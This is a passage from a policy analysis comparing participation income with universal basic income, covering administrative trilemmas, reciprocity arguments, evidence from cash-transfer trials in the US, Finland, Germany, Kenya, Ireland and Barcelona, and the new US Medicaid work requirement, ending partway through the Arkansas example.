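De Wispelaere and Stirton argue that a participation income can't combine the three features its supporters want: a broad definition of participation, a real requirement to take part, and cheap, unintrusive administration. If a government keeps the definition broad but checks weakly, it will pay almost anyone who applies, and the scheme will in effect be a UBI. If it counts only activities that leave a record, such as jobs and college courses, checking will be cheap, but the scheme will resemble workfare and leave out much of the unpaid work that Atkinson wanted to include. If it enforces a broad definition strictly, administration will be expensive and officials will have to pry into people's lives.

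To show why, they try to write the rule and judge each draft by three standards from the legal scholar Colin Diver: whether people can understand it, whether officials can easily apply it to a particular case, and whether it pays the people the policy is meant to pay.

One draft of the rule requires at least ten hours a week of employment, self-employment, volunteering for a charity, study at a university or college, or care for a dependent parent, child or spouse. This is easy to understand, and an official who knows the facts can apply it. But it wrongly excludes a man who looks after his disabled brother and a woman learning a trade outside college. It also pays someone who signs up for an undemanding course just to get the money, and people could set up charities for the same purpose.

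Another draft pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". The disabled man's brother could now qualify, and an official could turn away the sham charity. But people disagree about which activities are valuable and how much time counts as substantial. One official might pay a man who runs a chess club for teenagers, while an official in the next town refuses a man who does the same. The wording would give neither the rejected man nor a court hearing his appeal much basis for judging whether the refusal was right.

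The last draft replaces the general phrase with a detailed table of jobs, voluntary posts, courses, disabilities and kinds of care. A complete table would direct payments to the right people and leave officials little to decide, but its drafters would have to foresee every useful thing a person might do. The result would be too long for most claimants to understand, and officials might not master it either. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite research on US welfare offices, where the list of standard forms alone ran to 33 pages. Overloaded staff there relied on rules of thumb, favored easy cases and ignored procedures they found cumbersome. More detailed rules could therefore increase officials' discretion, although they were meant to limit it.

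Care at home is the hardest activity to check under any of the drafts. Employers keep payroll records and colleges keep lists of students, but nobody keeps a reliable record of who looks after whom at home. If a woman says she spends ten hours a week caring for her father, an official would have to visit repeatedly, question the father or ask the neighbors to verify it. If the office takes her word for it, anyone with an aging parent can make the same claim. Her hours may also change with his health from week to week, so a decision that was correct in March could be wrong by May.

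A government could avoid some of this by checking the father's needs instead. If doctors have already established that he needs help every day, the office could assume that someone is providing it and pay the relative he names. This would work less well for a man with early dementia and no diagnosis, or for three sisters who share the care. It also would not prove that the named relative provides any care.

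Mistakes can be serious for people who depend on the payment. In the main US cash welfare program for families, most penalties were for missing an appointment or filling in a form incorrectly, and some families lost their entire benefit as a result. Carers are especially likely to miss appointments, since the person they care for may fall ill that day.

De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that the political compromise would break down as well. Supporters of a UBI can back a participation income if they expect lenient checks, and supporters of work requirements can back it if they expect strict ones, but one side will be disappointed once officials draft the rules. The philosopher Brian Barry expected the checks to be so costly and intrusive that a government would either abandon the scheme or drop the condition and pay a UBI. De Wispelaere and Stirton reply that the government could just as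 easily tighten the rules until only workfare was left. The title of their 2018 article, listed in BIEN's *Political Quarterly special issue on Tony Atkinson’s Participation Income* (2018), describes the case against the idea as "Political, Not Merely Administrative".

The trilemma is less severe while most people have jobs. If officials can use payroll, pension, college and disability records to settle the claims of 80 adults in every 100, they need to examine only the other 20. They could check those carefully, or tolerate some false claims. But if AI eliminates the jobs of 20 of the 80, the number of cases to examine doubles, just as tax revenue falls. The government could avoid examining the new cases by treating everyone who is unemployed as available for work, as Atkinson's list allows. But when there are few jobs to apply for, being available requires almost nothing. Job loss would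 therefore make a participation income more like a UBI, even if the rules stayed the same.

### Reciprocity

Some defenders of a participation income think it is fair to require a contribution, and would do so even if voters did not insist. The political theorist Stuart White argues that people who choose to share in what others produce should make a productive effort in return. McGann and Murphy trace this principle to theories of equality such as those of John Rawls and Elizabeth Anderson, and point out that the effort need not be a paid job. In Anderson's view, for example, a daughter who looks after her father meets the obligation.

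Robert Goodin makes a more practical case in Boston Review, in an essay written before the trilemma. He thinks it is politically impossible to give people "something for nothing" while their neighbors work for a living, and that recipients often feel better about a payment if they can give something back. He suggests starting with workfare and gradually counting more activities. Australia already let some unemployed people meet their obligations through voluntary work, including home care and keeping people company. For those over 21, the requirement was 30 hours a fortnight. If enough activities counted, Goodin argues, workfare would come close to a participation income. He concedes that everything depends on who decides what is useful, and that at its worst the scheme could be as oppressive as "the most tyrannical labor exchange".

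Supporters of a UBI dispute that fairness requires conditions. In *How Unconditional Basic Income encourages reciprocity*, Neves argues that an unconditional payment can lead people to reciprocate. AI could also weaken White's argument. If machines produce most of a country's goods, someone living on a UBI would rely less on other people's labor than they would today. They would still benefit from the work of people who care for the old and the sick, though, so there would be some reason to expect them to help.

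A government might want a condition for the sake of reciprocity, but reciprocity doesn't help it check whether people meet that condition. It even makes the trilemma harder to resolve, because anyone who thinks it unfair to pay people who contribute nothing will object to weak checks. White has also suggested combining unconditional payments for a limited time with conditional payments that have no time limit. A woman could then care for her father through the last six months of his life without having to prove that she was doing so, but someone who cares for a disabled son for 30 years would eventually have to prove it to an official.

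### Paying for unmet needs

A government could make the condition easier to check by paying only for work that organizations arrange. In *A defence of participation income*, Pérez-Muñoz (2015) proposes turning the payment into a civic service program that meets needs private businesses neglect. According to McGann and Murphy, his examples include neighborhood clean-ups, environmental projects, education and volunteering in homeless shelters. In *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, he argues that such a program would meet more of these needs than a UBI, which lets recipients decide whether to help.

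This seems right about the needs. A shelter that requires someone at the desk on Tuesday nights can't rely on people with free time turning up. Attendance is also easy to check, because the shelter keeps a rota. But Pérez-Muñoz solves the checking problem by focusing on organized service, and a woman caring for her father at home has no supervisor to sign her timesheet. If she had to volunteer elsewhere to receive the payment, she would have less time to care for him.

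Hourly pay for organized service would also fall as the hours increased. At £75 a week, ten hours of service would earn £7.50 an hour, above the 2014 British minimum wage of £6.31, but twenty hours would earn only £3.75. A government that kept increasing the hours would get public services done for less than the legal minimum, and people with no other income could hardly refuse. Pérez-Muñoz recognizes a related danger, that officials may choose activities opaquely and in ways that disadvantage the people who most need the money.

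### Light conditions and activities chosen with citizens

McGann and Murphy would keep the condition but enforce it lightly. They would count care, volunteering, environmental work and political participation, and rely on people's wish to do something worthwhile more than on monitoring and penalties. *Enabling Participation Income for an Eco-Social State* (Laruffa, McGann and Murphy, 2021) replies to De Wispelaere and Stirton. It proposes that citizens help decide which activities count, so that officials don't have to impose a list, and that nobody lose the payment as a punishment.

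The main example comes from the Netherlands, where several municipalities ran "trust experiments" with people on social assistance. Recipients could volunteer, study or care for someone, and advisers worked with them to draw up plans based on what the recipients considered important. The municipalities still expected everyone to do something useful, but did not monitor them closely. An evaluation found that participants' wellbeing, perceived health and employment improved more than those of a reference group. In Scotland, councils and charities ran a similar voluntary program for lone parents, and 30% of participants entered paid work, but that figure alone does not show how many would have found jobs anyway.

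Laruffa and colleagues acknowledge that these programs concentrated on employment and depended on close cooperation between councils and community groups. A town with few such groups would have little to offer participants. Still, the examples suggest that people often take part without being threatened, which weakens the case for strict checks.

Even so, an unenforced requirement is De Wispelaere and Stirton's first way out of the trilemma, a broad definition with weak checks. Laruffa and colleagues say that the Dutch payments did not become a UBI because recipients still had to pass a means test. The means test, not the participation requirement, therefore limited who got the money. Laruffa and colleagues' own version would also have an income limit, though a fairly high one, and would count only the individual's income and withdraw the payment gradually. Counting only individual income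 meets Atkinson's objection to household tests, but the gradual withdrawal would still take part of each extra pound a recipient earned.

### A top-up above a guaranteed minimum

*The Case for a Participation Income* (Hiilamo and Komp, 2018) identifies elements of a participation income in the job programs of Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands. Heikki Hiilamo, a Finnish social policy professor, then developed a revised model in his 2022 book *Participation Income*, which he summarizes in *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model*. He thinks assessing an entire population to exclude a small minority would be a "nightmarish endeavour". He also objects that Atkinson's plan could leave people who don't meet the participation condition with nothing, and that a list of activities imposed from above would keep recipients in a subordinate position.

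Hiilamo would first guarantee everyone a minimum income. People who now rely on social assistance could then receive a participation income on top of it for activities they had helped to choose. Anyone who stopped taking part would lose the top-up but keep the minimum. In *Review of participation income*, Jang (2023), who supports basic income, is sympathetic to Hiilamo's book but finds that it offers no "magical solution" to the conflict between paying everyone and requiring a contribution.

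Jang is right that the conflict remains, but Hiilamo does more than the others to make it manageable. Officials would assess far fewer people, and their mistakes would do less harm. If they wrongly refused a woman who cares for her father, she could still buy food, and a false claim would cost the government only the top-up. A government could therefore keep a broad definition and accept fairly light checks without paying the full cost of a UBI, although voters who care strongly about reciprocity might still object to false claims.

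Hiilamo's proposal gives up much of what Atkinson wanted. The guaranteed minimum would do more than the top-up to prevent poverty, and a government would have to fund that minimum before it paid anyone for taking part. Restricting the top-up to people on social assistance also brings back a means test. A carer who earned just enough from a part-time job to stay off social assistance would get no top-up, whereas Atkinson would have paid her the full participation income.

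## Trials of unconditional cash

Supporters of a UBI expect that many people with a secure income would look after relatives and help their communities without officials checking that they do. Trials of unconditional cash can test part of this by measuring how the money changes people's work, wellbeing and use of time.

### Work and earnings in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty level. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

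Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked somewhat less. The table gives their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors they report.

| Outcome | Average in the $50 group | Effect of the larger payment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (payroll records and surveys) | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
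| Employed (surveys only) | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to 0.1 |
| Weekly hours of work | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Weekly hours, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Annual wages | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to $200 |
| Annual household income, without the payments | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

The researchers prefer the first estimate of employment, because people's memories of their jobs are less reliable than payroll records. They also think the survey question on household income overstated the loss, which they put closer to $3,200 a year. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their households were about $8,200 better off and lost 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar. The fall in participants' own income accounts for 16 of those cents.

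Most of the reduction came from people who had no job for a time, rather than people who cut their hours. Many low-paid jobs do not let workers choose their hours. The effect grew in the second and third years, then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, recipients were still somewhat less likely to appear in payroll records, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

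Recipients could afford to wait for a better job, but on average they did not get one. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Their hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. They also found no improvement in benefits, training or job security.

### Whether free time became care

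The researchers asked people to record whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute steps, to find out what they did instead of working. Leisure took up the largest share of the freed time. Recipients spent an estimated 0.9 more hours a week on leisure with other people, 0.5 more on leisure alone and 0.7 more on housework and errands. These estimates are uncertain, and neither increase in leisure is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of activities tested. Economists and other forecasters had expected much larger changes, including an average of 4.8 extra hours a week of leisure with other people.

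Time spent on child care hardly changed, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small effects on it. The diaries also show no statistically significant change in care for other people or in community activity, and separate surveys detected no change in elder care or volunteering. The researchers do not claim to have ruled out small increases in these other activities.

Parents gave more positive accounts in interviews. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, one father, Nathan, halved his 50-hour work week and spent the time fishing, gardening and fixing cars with his four-year-old son. A mother, Bethany, left her job to homeschool three children, two of whom had recently been diagnosed with autism and ADHD. Many of the 117 parents interviewed for OpenResearch's *Buying Back Time* said that less financial stress and more flexible work made it easier to be present with their children.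 These accounts show what some families could do with the money, but the diaries are better evidence of how common such changes were.

Parents may also have used the same hours differently. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. They also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children, possibly because they were watching more carefully. Sarah Miller, one of the researchers, writes in a summary on her page *New Research* that the poorest parents used more child care provided by others, and that most measures of school performance did not change.

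The Baby's First Years trial gave 400 low-income mothers of newborns in four US cities $333 a month and another 600 mothers $20 a month. The Samuel DuBois Cook Center reports that after three years there were no statistically significant differences between the two groups in mothers' paid work, their wellbeing or the time their children spent in child care.

The OpenResearch trial provides less evidence about care for aging or disabled relatives. No participant was over 40 when it began, and people usually start looking after frail parents later than that. In the comparison group, only about 2% said they were not working because they were caring for an older person. To protect participants' benefits, the organizers also excluded households that received Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled. This kept out many of the families with someone who needed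 daily help. A 55-year-old who wants to leave her job to look after her mother might use $1,000 a month quite differently from a 28-year-old with no one to care for.

### Wellbeing over three years

Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the cash led to large improvements in stress and food security in the first year, but these soon faded. By the second year, recipients' mental health was no better than the comparison group's. Averaged over the whole trial, the researchers can rule out an improvement of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 51st percentile.

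Life satisfaction followed the same course, and by the end of the trial the estimates were slightly but not significantly negative. Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to having the money. Inflation may have contributed, because US prices rose about 18% during the trial while the payment stayed at $1,000. If the researchers had stopped after a year, as many pilots do, they would have reported a clear success.

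Recipients went to the dentist and the hospital more, and spent about $20 a month more on medical care, but their physical health did not measurably improve. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* also reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society.

### Smaller American pilots

Other American pilots have produced more encouraging figures on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But Corinth and Mayhew note that only four of those trials paid 500 people or more. The others were so small that chance could hide an effect of a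 few points or make one appear where there was none.

The payments were also usually smaller or made over a shorter period. Vivalt and colleagues describe a trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid 1,067 people $400 a month for nine months, or $3,600 in total, and found no significant effect on employment or hours. In Compton, California, 695 households received about $450 a month for two years, and their income from other sources fell moderately. An OpenResearch participant received $36,000, which makes it easier to go without a job for several months.

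Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programs. The group campaigns for guaranteed income, and its review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. A rise in employment during a program proves little without a comparison group. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' employment rate rose from 58% to 72% as the economy recovered from the pandemic, while the comparison group's rate rose from 59% to 74%.

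The pilots support the claim that unconditional cash is easy to administer. In the City of Alexandria's *Alexandria Recurring Income for Success and Equity* (2026), the final report on a pilot in Virginia, participants generally found it easier to apply for the cash than for other benefits. Some still worried about stigma or about feeling obliged to share the money.

### Finland, Germany and Kenya

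Trials in three other countries found no fall in work. They differed from the OpenResearch trial, and from each other, in whom they paid and what the cash replaced.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | About 173,000 unemployed people |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people |
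| Kenya, long-term payment, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | 100 villages |

Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, chose people who were already receiving unemployment benefits and replaced their basic benefit with an equal sum, €560 a month. Recipients without a job had about as much money as before but no longer had to look for work to receive it. Those who found a job kept the payment on top of their wages. The trial therefore tested the effect of dropping the conditions and letting people keep the benefit when they work, rather than the effect of making them richer.

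Employment barely changed in the first year. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the new rules cut the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. This larger reward for working brought few people into jobs, which suggests that other obstacles, such as health or a lack of skills, mattered more. In the second year, recipients worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group. The cash may not explain all of the difference, because the government tightened unemployment benefit rules at the start of 2018, which affected the comparison group more.

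Recipients in Finland rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less stress. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. In interviews with 81 recipients, some said the security had helped them volunteer or care for family and neighbors. As with the American parents, we cannot tell from the interviews how many people did more of this than they would have anyway.

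The German participants were better off, with net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month before the trial, and most had jobs. A private association, Mein Grundeinkommen, raised the money from donors, and researchers led by the German Institute for Economic Research studied the effects. In the results, published in 2025, recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients saved much of the money and were more likely than the comparison group to change jobs.

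The trial had so few recipients, though, that it could have missed an effect as large as the one in Texas and Illinois. If weekly hours in such a group have a standard deviation of ten, the margin of error is nearly two hours either way, more than the 1.3-hour reduction OpenResearch found. It also matters that the trial included no partners, because about half the reduction in the American households came from the participant's partner.

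*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* reports better mental health and greater life satisfaction among the German recipients, with gains of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than any Miller and colleagues found after the first year. A single person with a steady wage may get more lasting security from €1,200 a month than a poor family that spends it all on rent and food. The German comparison group may also have felt disappointed, because more than two million people had applied for the payments and those who missed out knew it, whereas the American comparison group at least received $50.

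In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages. It promised some of them twelve years of monthly payments, gave 80 others the same monthly sum for only two years, and gave another 71 a single payment of about $500 per person. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, measured the effects about two years after the payments began. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage labor into self-employment, such as running small shops. Businesses grew more in the villages promised twelve years of payments than in those promised two, even though adults in both groups had received about the same amount by then. Many people in the twelve-year villages pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the whole pot, and this gave them enough to invest.

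An earlier survey during the pandemic found that people in the paid villages were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely to report hunger than those in the comparison villages, and somewhat less likely to be depressed. The recipients were so poor that 75 cents a day could determine whether they ate. It could also buy stock for a shop that no bank would have financed. Most American recipients didn't have such basic needs or such profitable uses for small sums, and only a few started businesses.

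Paying everyone in a village also gives its shopkeepers more customers. In another GiveDirectly program in Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and that prices rose by only about 0.1%. But the money came from foreign donors. A national scheme would need taxes, which would offset at least part of the gain.

### Ireland's payment to artists

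In a trial that began in 2022, Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, whose field the government considers socially valuable. A lottery selected them from applicants who had shown that they worked in the arts. Recipients did not have to produce anything or report their hours to keep the money. Another 1,000 eligible applicants formed a comparison group.

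The scheme increased artistic work. After six months, recipients spent about 3.5 hours a week more on it than the comparison group, and less time on other jobs. The state got this increase without checking that recipients did the work, probably because it had chosen people who already wanted to do more. The extra hours were expensive, at about €93 each (€325 a week for 3.5 hours). Most of the payment was therefore deadweight, unless the aim was to give artists a decent living.

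The government's consultants, Alma Economics, estimated in 2025 that every euro of public money returned €1.39 in benefits to society. The benefits came to about €100 million, against a net cost of about €72 million after higher tax receipts and lower spending on other welfare payments. But around €80 million of the benefits was the value the consultants placed on recipients' improved wellbeing. Without it, the return drops to about 28 cents per euro. Counting wellbeing is reasonable, since improving it is one of the main reasons to give people money. However, the estimate depends on the euro value assigned to each point of reported wellbeing, and such gains can fade, as they did in the OpenResearch trial.

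The government extended the pilot into early 2026, and in February it announced a successor that would pay 2,000 artists the same €325 a week for three years. Artists selected for the successor cannot take part in the following round. An artist might therefore plan her career around three years of support but could not rely on it as permanent income.

A similar payment to people who already look after relatives would avoid much of the checking that a participation income requires, but officials would still have to decide who counts as a carer. The Irish results do not show that people outside a field would enter it if the government paid everyone.

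### People whose jobs have gone

Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, argues that the OpenResearch results undermine simplistic claims that unconditional payments make people unwilling to work. That is a fair reading of a reduction of 1.3 hours a week. But people's willingness to work matters less if AI removes a large share of jobs, because employers would then have too few jobs for the people who want them.

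The size of the payment is a harder problem. In the third year of the trial, the comparison group's average personal income was about $38,200, excluding their $50 payments. A worker who lost all of that and received $12,000 a year instead would have less than a third of her old income. Participants mostly used the cash to supplement wages, so the trial cannot show how people would live on the cash alone or whether they would feel secure.

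Finland's trial comes closer to the situation of people who lose jobs to AI, since its recipients were unemployed from the start. It suggests that dropping the requirement to look for work does little harm to employment and may make people less anxious. That finding is useful for a government that expects many people to search for jobs that do not exist. But Finnish recipients could still claim housing support and other benefits, which many laid-off Americans would not get.

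The findings on care are also hard to extend to people with no job. The American recipients gained an hour or two a week, which is too little time to take on the daily care of a parent. Someone who loses a full-time job gains 40 hours. She might spend much of that time on her family or a local charity, especially if her friends were also out of work and could join her, or she might withdraw from other people. The trials give little reason to expect that cash alone would lead people to spend their free time on care.

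Stigma could make things worse. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) attributes the stigma of receiving benefits to social norms that value wage labor. Those norms might weaken if nearly everyone received the same payment, but these trials could not test that. They also could not separate the effects of losing income from the effects of losing a job's routine and company. To do that, researchers would need to pay one group to work and give another group the same sum without work, as a team did in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh.

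## What happens when payment depends on participation: Barcelona and US Medicaid

A participation income gives people a reason to volunteer or study that unconditional cash does not, because they can lose the money if they stop. Barcelona tried something similar with about a thousand poor households, requiring some of them to attend a program in return for an income top-up. The United States is applying such a condition to far more people. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, will have to work, study or do community service for 80 hours a month to keep their coverage, unless they are exempt.

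### Barcelona's cash and programs

From December 2017 to October 2019, Barcelona's city council topped up the incomes of poor households in ten neighborhoods, in a trial called B-MINCOME. A family of four with no other income could receive up to €1,297 a month. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos report in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* that households that took up the payment got an average of €492 a month. Nobody had to look for work, but the payment shrank as household income rose. Some households lost a euro of the payment for every extra euro they earned, while others lost only 25 to 35 cents.

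The council held a lottery that gave 1,000 households a place and put 383 in a comparison group. Of the 1,000, 450 received only cash. The council assigned the others to one of four programs as well:

- The training program combined a 340-hour course with a full-time job for a year, in fields such as recycling and care services.
- The entrepreneurship program helped people start cooperatives and similar businesses, or get work experience in one.
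- The community program ran workshops in which people planned local projects, such as a photo exhibition or a neighborhood tour.
- The renovation program offered grants to do up a spare room and rent it out, but it barely got started.

Lluís Torrens, one of the project's directors, calls Barcelona's community program a "participation income" in his presentation *Projecte B-Mincome de l'Ajuntament de BCN*. Yet it was the only program that the council did not make compulsory for anyone, so no one had to volunteer to get paid. Riutort, Laín and Julià (2023), in *Basic Income at Municipal Level*, explain that people take part in community life for its own sake, so nobody can be obliged to do it. They cite De Wispelaere and Stirton's case against a participation income.

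In each of the other programs, the council told about half the participants that they had to attend. Laín (2019), in *Report on the preliminary results of the B-MINCOME project (2017-2018)*, counted how many were active in March 2019.

| Program | Active where attendance was required | Active where it was voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Training and employment | 60 of 76 (79%) | 55 of 76 (72%) |
| Entrepreneurship | 38 of 48 (79%) | 20 of 51 (39%) |
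| Room renovation | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Community participation | No such group | 119 of 276 (43%) |

The requirement roughly doubled attendance at the entrepreneurship program, raising it by 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. In the training program, attendance was only seven points higher with the requirement, with a margin of about 14, so the requirement may have made no difference there. The training led to a year's paid work, which was probably reason enough to attend.

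It is unclear how strictly the council enforced the requirement. Laín lists ten households as no longer active because they had not met the minimum level of participation. But Verlaat and colleagues saw signs that the council did not enforce attendance, and treat all the programs as voluntary. The attendance figures are better evidence of how people respond to being told they must attend than of how they respond to penalties.

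Fewer than half the people assigned to the community program were active in March 2019. Verlaat and colleagues report that about two-thirds of households took part, which suggests that many started and then stopped. If the council had paid only those who attended, most of the 276 assigned would have risked losing their income that month. Some would have come to keep the money. Others may have been busy caring for their children, since more than four-fifths of the households in the trial had a child under 16, and Atkinson would have counted that care as participation.

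### Work, wellbeing and community ties

Verlaat and colleagues compared 822 households that the lottery selected for payments with 378 in the comparison group. They left the training and renovation programs out of the analysis because of problems in running them. Near the end of the trial, 47% of the people in the comparison group who would have been the main recipients had a job. The share was 10.2 percentage points lower among main recipients offered the money (95% interval: 3.5 to 16.9 points). Employment stayed lower for at least six months after the payments stopped.

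This is more than twice the fall that OpenResearch found in Texas and Illinois, and the means test is probably one reason. In social security records, employment fell by 34% among households that lost a euro of benefit for every euro earned, and by 16% among those who lost less. A participation income would avoid this effect, although the taxes that paid for it might also discourage work.

Some recipients may have given up paid work to look after their families. Employment appears to have fallen more among women and among people with children. But the survey data do not show the difference between parents and others, and the researchers had no time diaries to check what people did instead.

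Adding a program to the cash made no clear difference to employment. Recipients assigned to the community or entrepreneurship program were 3.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than those who got only cash, but the 95% range runs from about 10 points less likely to 3 points more likely.

The money itself made people's lives better, at least at first. Laín found that after a year, recipients were 11 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to rate their wellbeing at seven or more out of ten, and about 10 points less likely to report going to bed hungry. Average life satisfaction rose in all the larger groups.

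| Group | People who answered both surveys | Life satisfaction in 2017 (0–10) | Life satisfaction in 2018 (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 302 | 4.94 | 6.35 |
| Community program, voluntary | 193 | 5.24 | 6.42 |
| Entrepreneurship, voluntary | 34 | 5.09 | 6.35 |
| Entrepreneurship, required | 37 | 5.03 | 6.30 |
| Training, voluntary | 52 | 5.27 | 7.02 |
| Training, required | 43 | 4.77 | 7.07 |

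Requiring people to attend the entrepreneurship program made almost no difference to how much their satisfaction rose. In the training program, satisfaction rose by 2.3 points among those who had to attend and 1.75 among those who did not. That difference could easily be chance with so few people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error is about one point. Both training groups ended up more satisfied than everyone else, perhaps because many had started their year-long jobs by then.

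Laín suggests that compulsory programs may have helped people by bringing them into contact with others. In their later article, Riutort and colleagues put more weight on whether people took part than on whether they were required to. Their view is plausible, but those who chose to attend may have been healthier or more outgoing from the start. By the second year, the early improvement in mental health had disappeared, though recipients were still more satisfied with life than the comparison group.

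The community program helped isolated people get to know their neighbors. Many participants in the trial were immigrant women who could read little Catalan or Spanish and had few social contacts. People in the program came to feel more at home in their neighborhoods and more willing to help improve them, but they did not join existing local associations or start new ones.

The surveys show less change. About 38% of the comparison group had taken part in a local organization in the past year, and Verlaat and colleagues estimate that the payments and programs together raised this by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 5.8 to a rise of 8.0. People assigned to a program reported more participation than people who got only cash, but they may have been counting the program itself. In the final results, people who got only cash were less likely than the comparison group to volunteer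 at least once a month. Laín found no such difference one year in, and the evaluators tested more than twenty outcomes, so the difference may be due to chance.

The trial therefore cannot show whether compulsion helps. Only about 130 people had to attend a program, and more than half of them were in the training program, which the main employment study excluded. The European Social Network (2020) also notes that the sample was too small.

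The scheme took a lot of administration, even with loose checks on attendance. Staff held around 400 information events, but only 54% of the 4,305 households they invited applied. Recipients had to report changes in income and send bank statements, and the council recalculated every payment each quarter. It did this centrally by computer, which left social workers free to advise people. A participation income would not need these income checks.

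### The 80-hour requirement

Congress added the Medicaid requirement to the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The requirement covers adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify for Medicaid mainly because their income is low, rather than for a reason such as pregnancy or disability. About 20 million people were in this group in 2025, according to *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, that tells states how to apply the law.

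People can meet the requirement with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or by studying at least half-time. They can also meet it by earning an equivalent income (American Hospital Association, 2026), which the law sets at 80 times the federal minimum wage of $7.25, or $580 a month. Someone who earns $20 an hour reaches that income in 29 hours, while a volunteer must do all 80.

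CMS counts community service only if it is part of a structured program under a public or nonprofit organization, and nonprofits must supervise the work and record dates and hours, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). A man who serves meals at a food bank can count his hours if the food bank logs them, but he can't count hours spent driving an elderly neighbor to the hospital and doing her shopping.

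Care for relatives does not count toward the 80 hours, but it can exempt a person from the requirement. ADvancing States' *Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists exemptions for parents and other carers of children aged 13 and under, and for carers of dependents with a disability. A parent therefore loses the exemption when their youngest child turns 14, unless the child is disabled or the parent qualifies in some other way.

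States have to check their existing data before they ask anyone for documents. These data include quarterly wage records and Social Security information, according to PBS News' *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that Nebraska and other states also plan to use Medicaid claims and data from credit rating agencies. If the data don't show that a person met the requirement or is exempt, the state sends her a notice, and she has 30 days to show it herself. If she doesn't, she loses her insurance, though she can reapply at any time.

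Data matching works better for employees and parents than for people who care for adults. A family's benefit file will often list a six-year-old child. Insurance claims may show that a woman's father has dementia, but not that she looks after him, and if he is over 65 his main insurer is probably Medicare, a separate federal program. She would have to know about the exemption, claim it and send whatever proof her state accepts. Even good records help only if officials act on them, and British officials often failed to act on data about carers' earnings.

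### The case for the requirement

CMS expects the requirement to lead people into work, education or volunteering, making them healthier, less isolated and more independent. It cites research linking stable jobs with better physical and mental health. It describes Medicaid for able-bodied adults as "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout" and wants to prioritize children, pregnant women, older people and people with disabilities. Food aid and cash welfare in the United States already have work requirements. Supporters can also appeal to White's principle of reciprocity.

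The research on health supports Medicaid work requirements less than it seems to. CMS acknowledges that good health helps people work, as well as the other way around. Evidence that workers are healthier cannot show that people will find jobs if the government threatens to take away their insurance. Some may need that insurance to pay for the treatment that keeps them able to work.

### Arkansas and Georgia

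Before the new law, CMS had approved similar requirements in 13 states, but only Arkansas and Georgia put them into practice. Arkansas began in June 2018 with people aged 30 to 49. They had to report their activities every month, at first only through a website, unless the state's own records showed they were exempt. After three months of missed reports or too few hours, they lost their coverage until the following calendar year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

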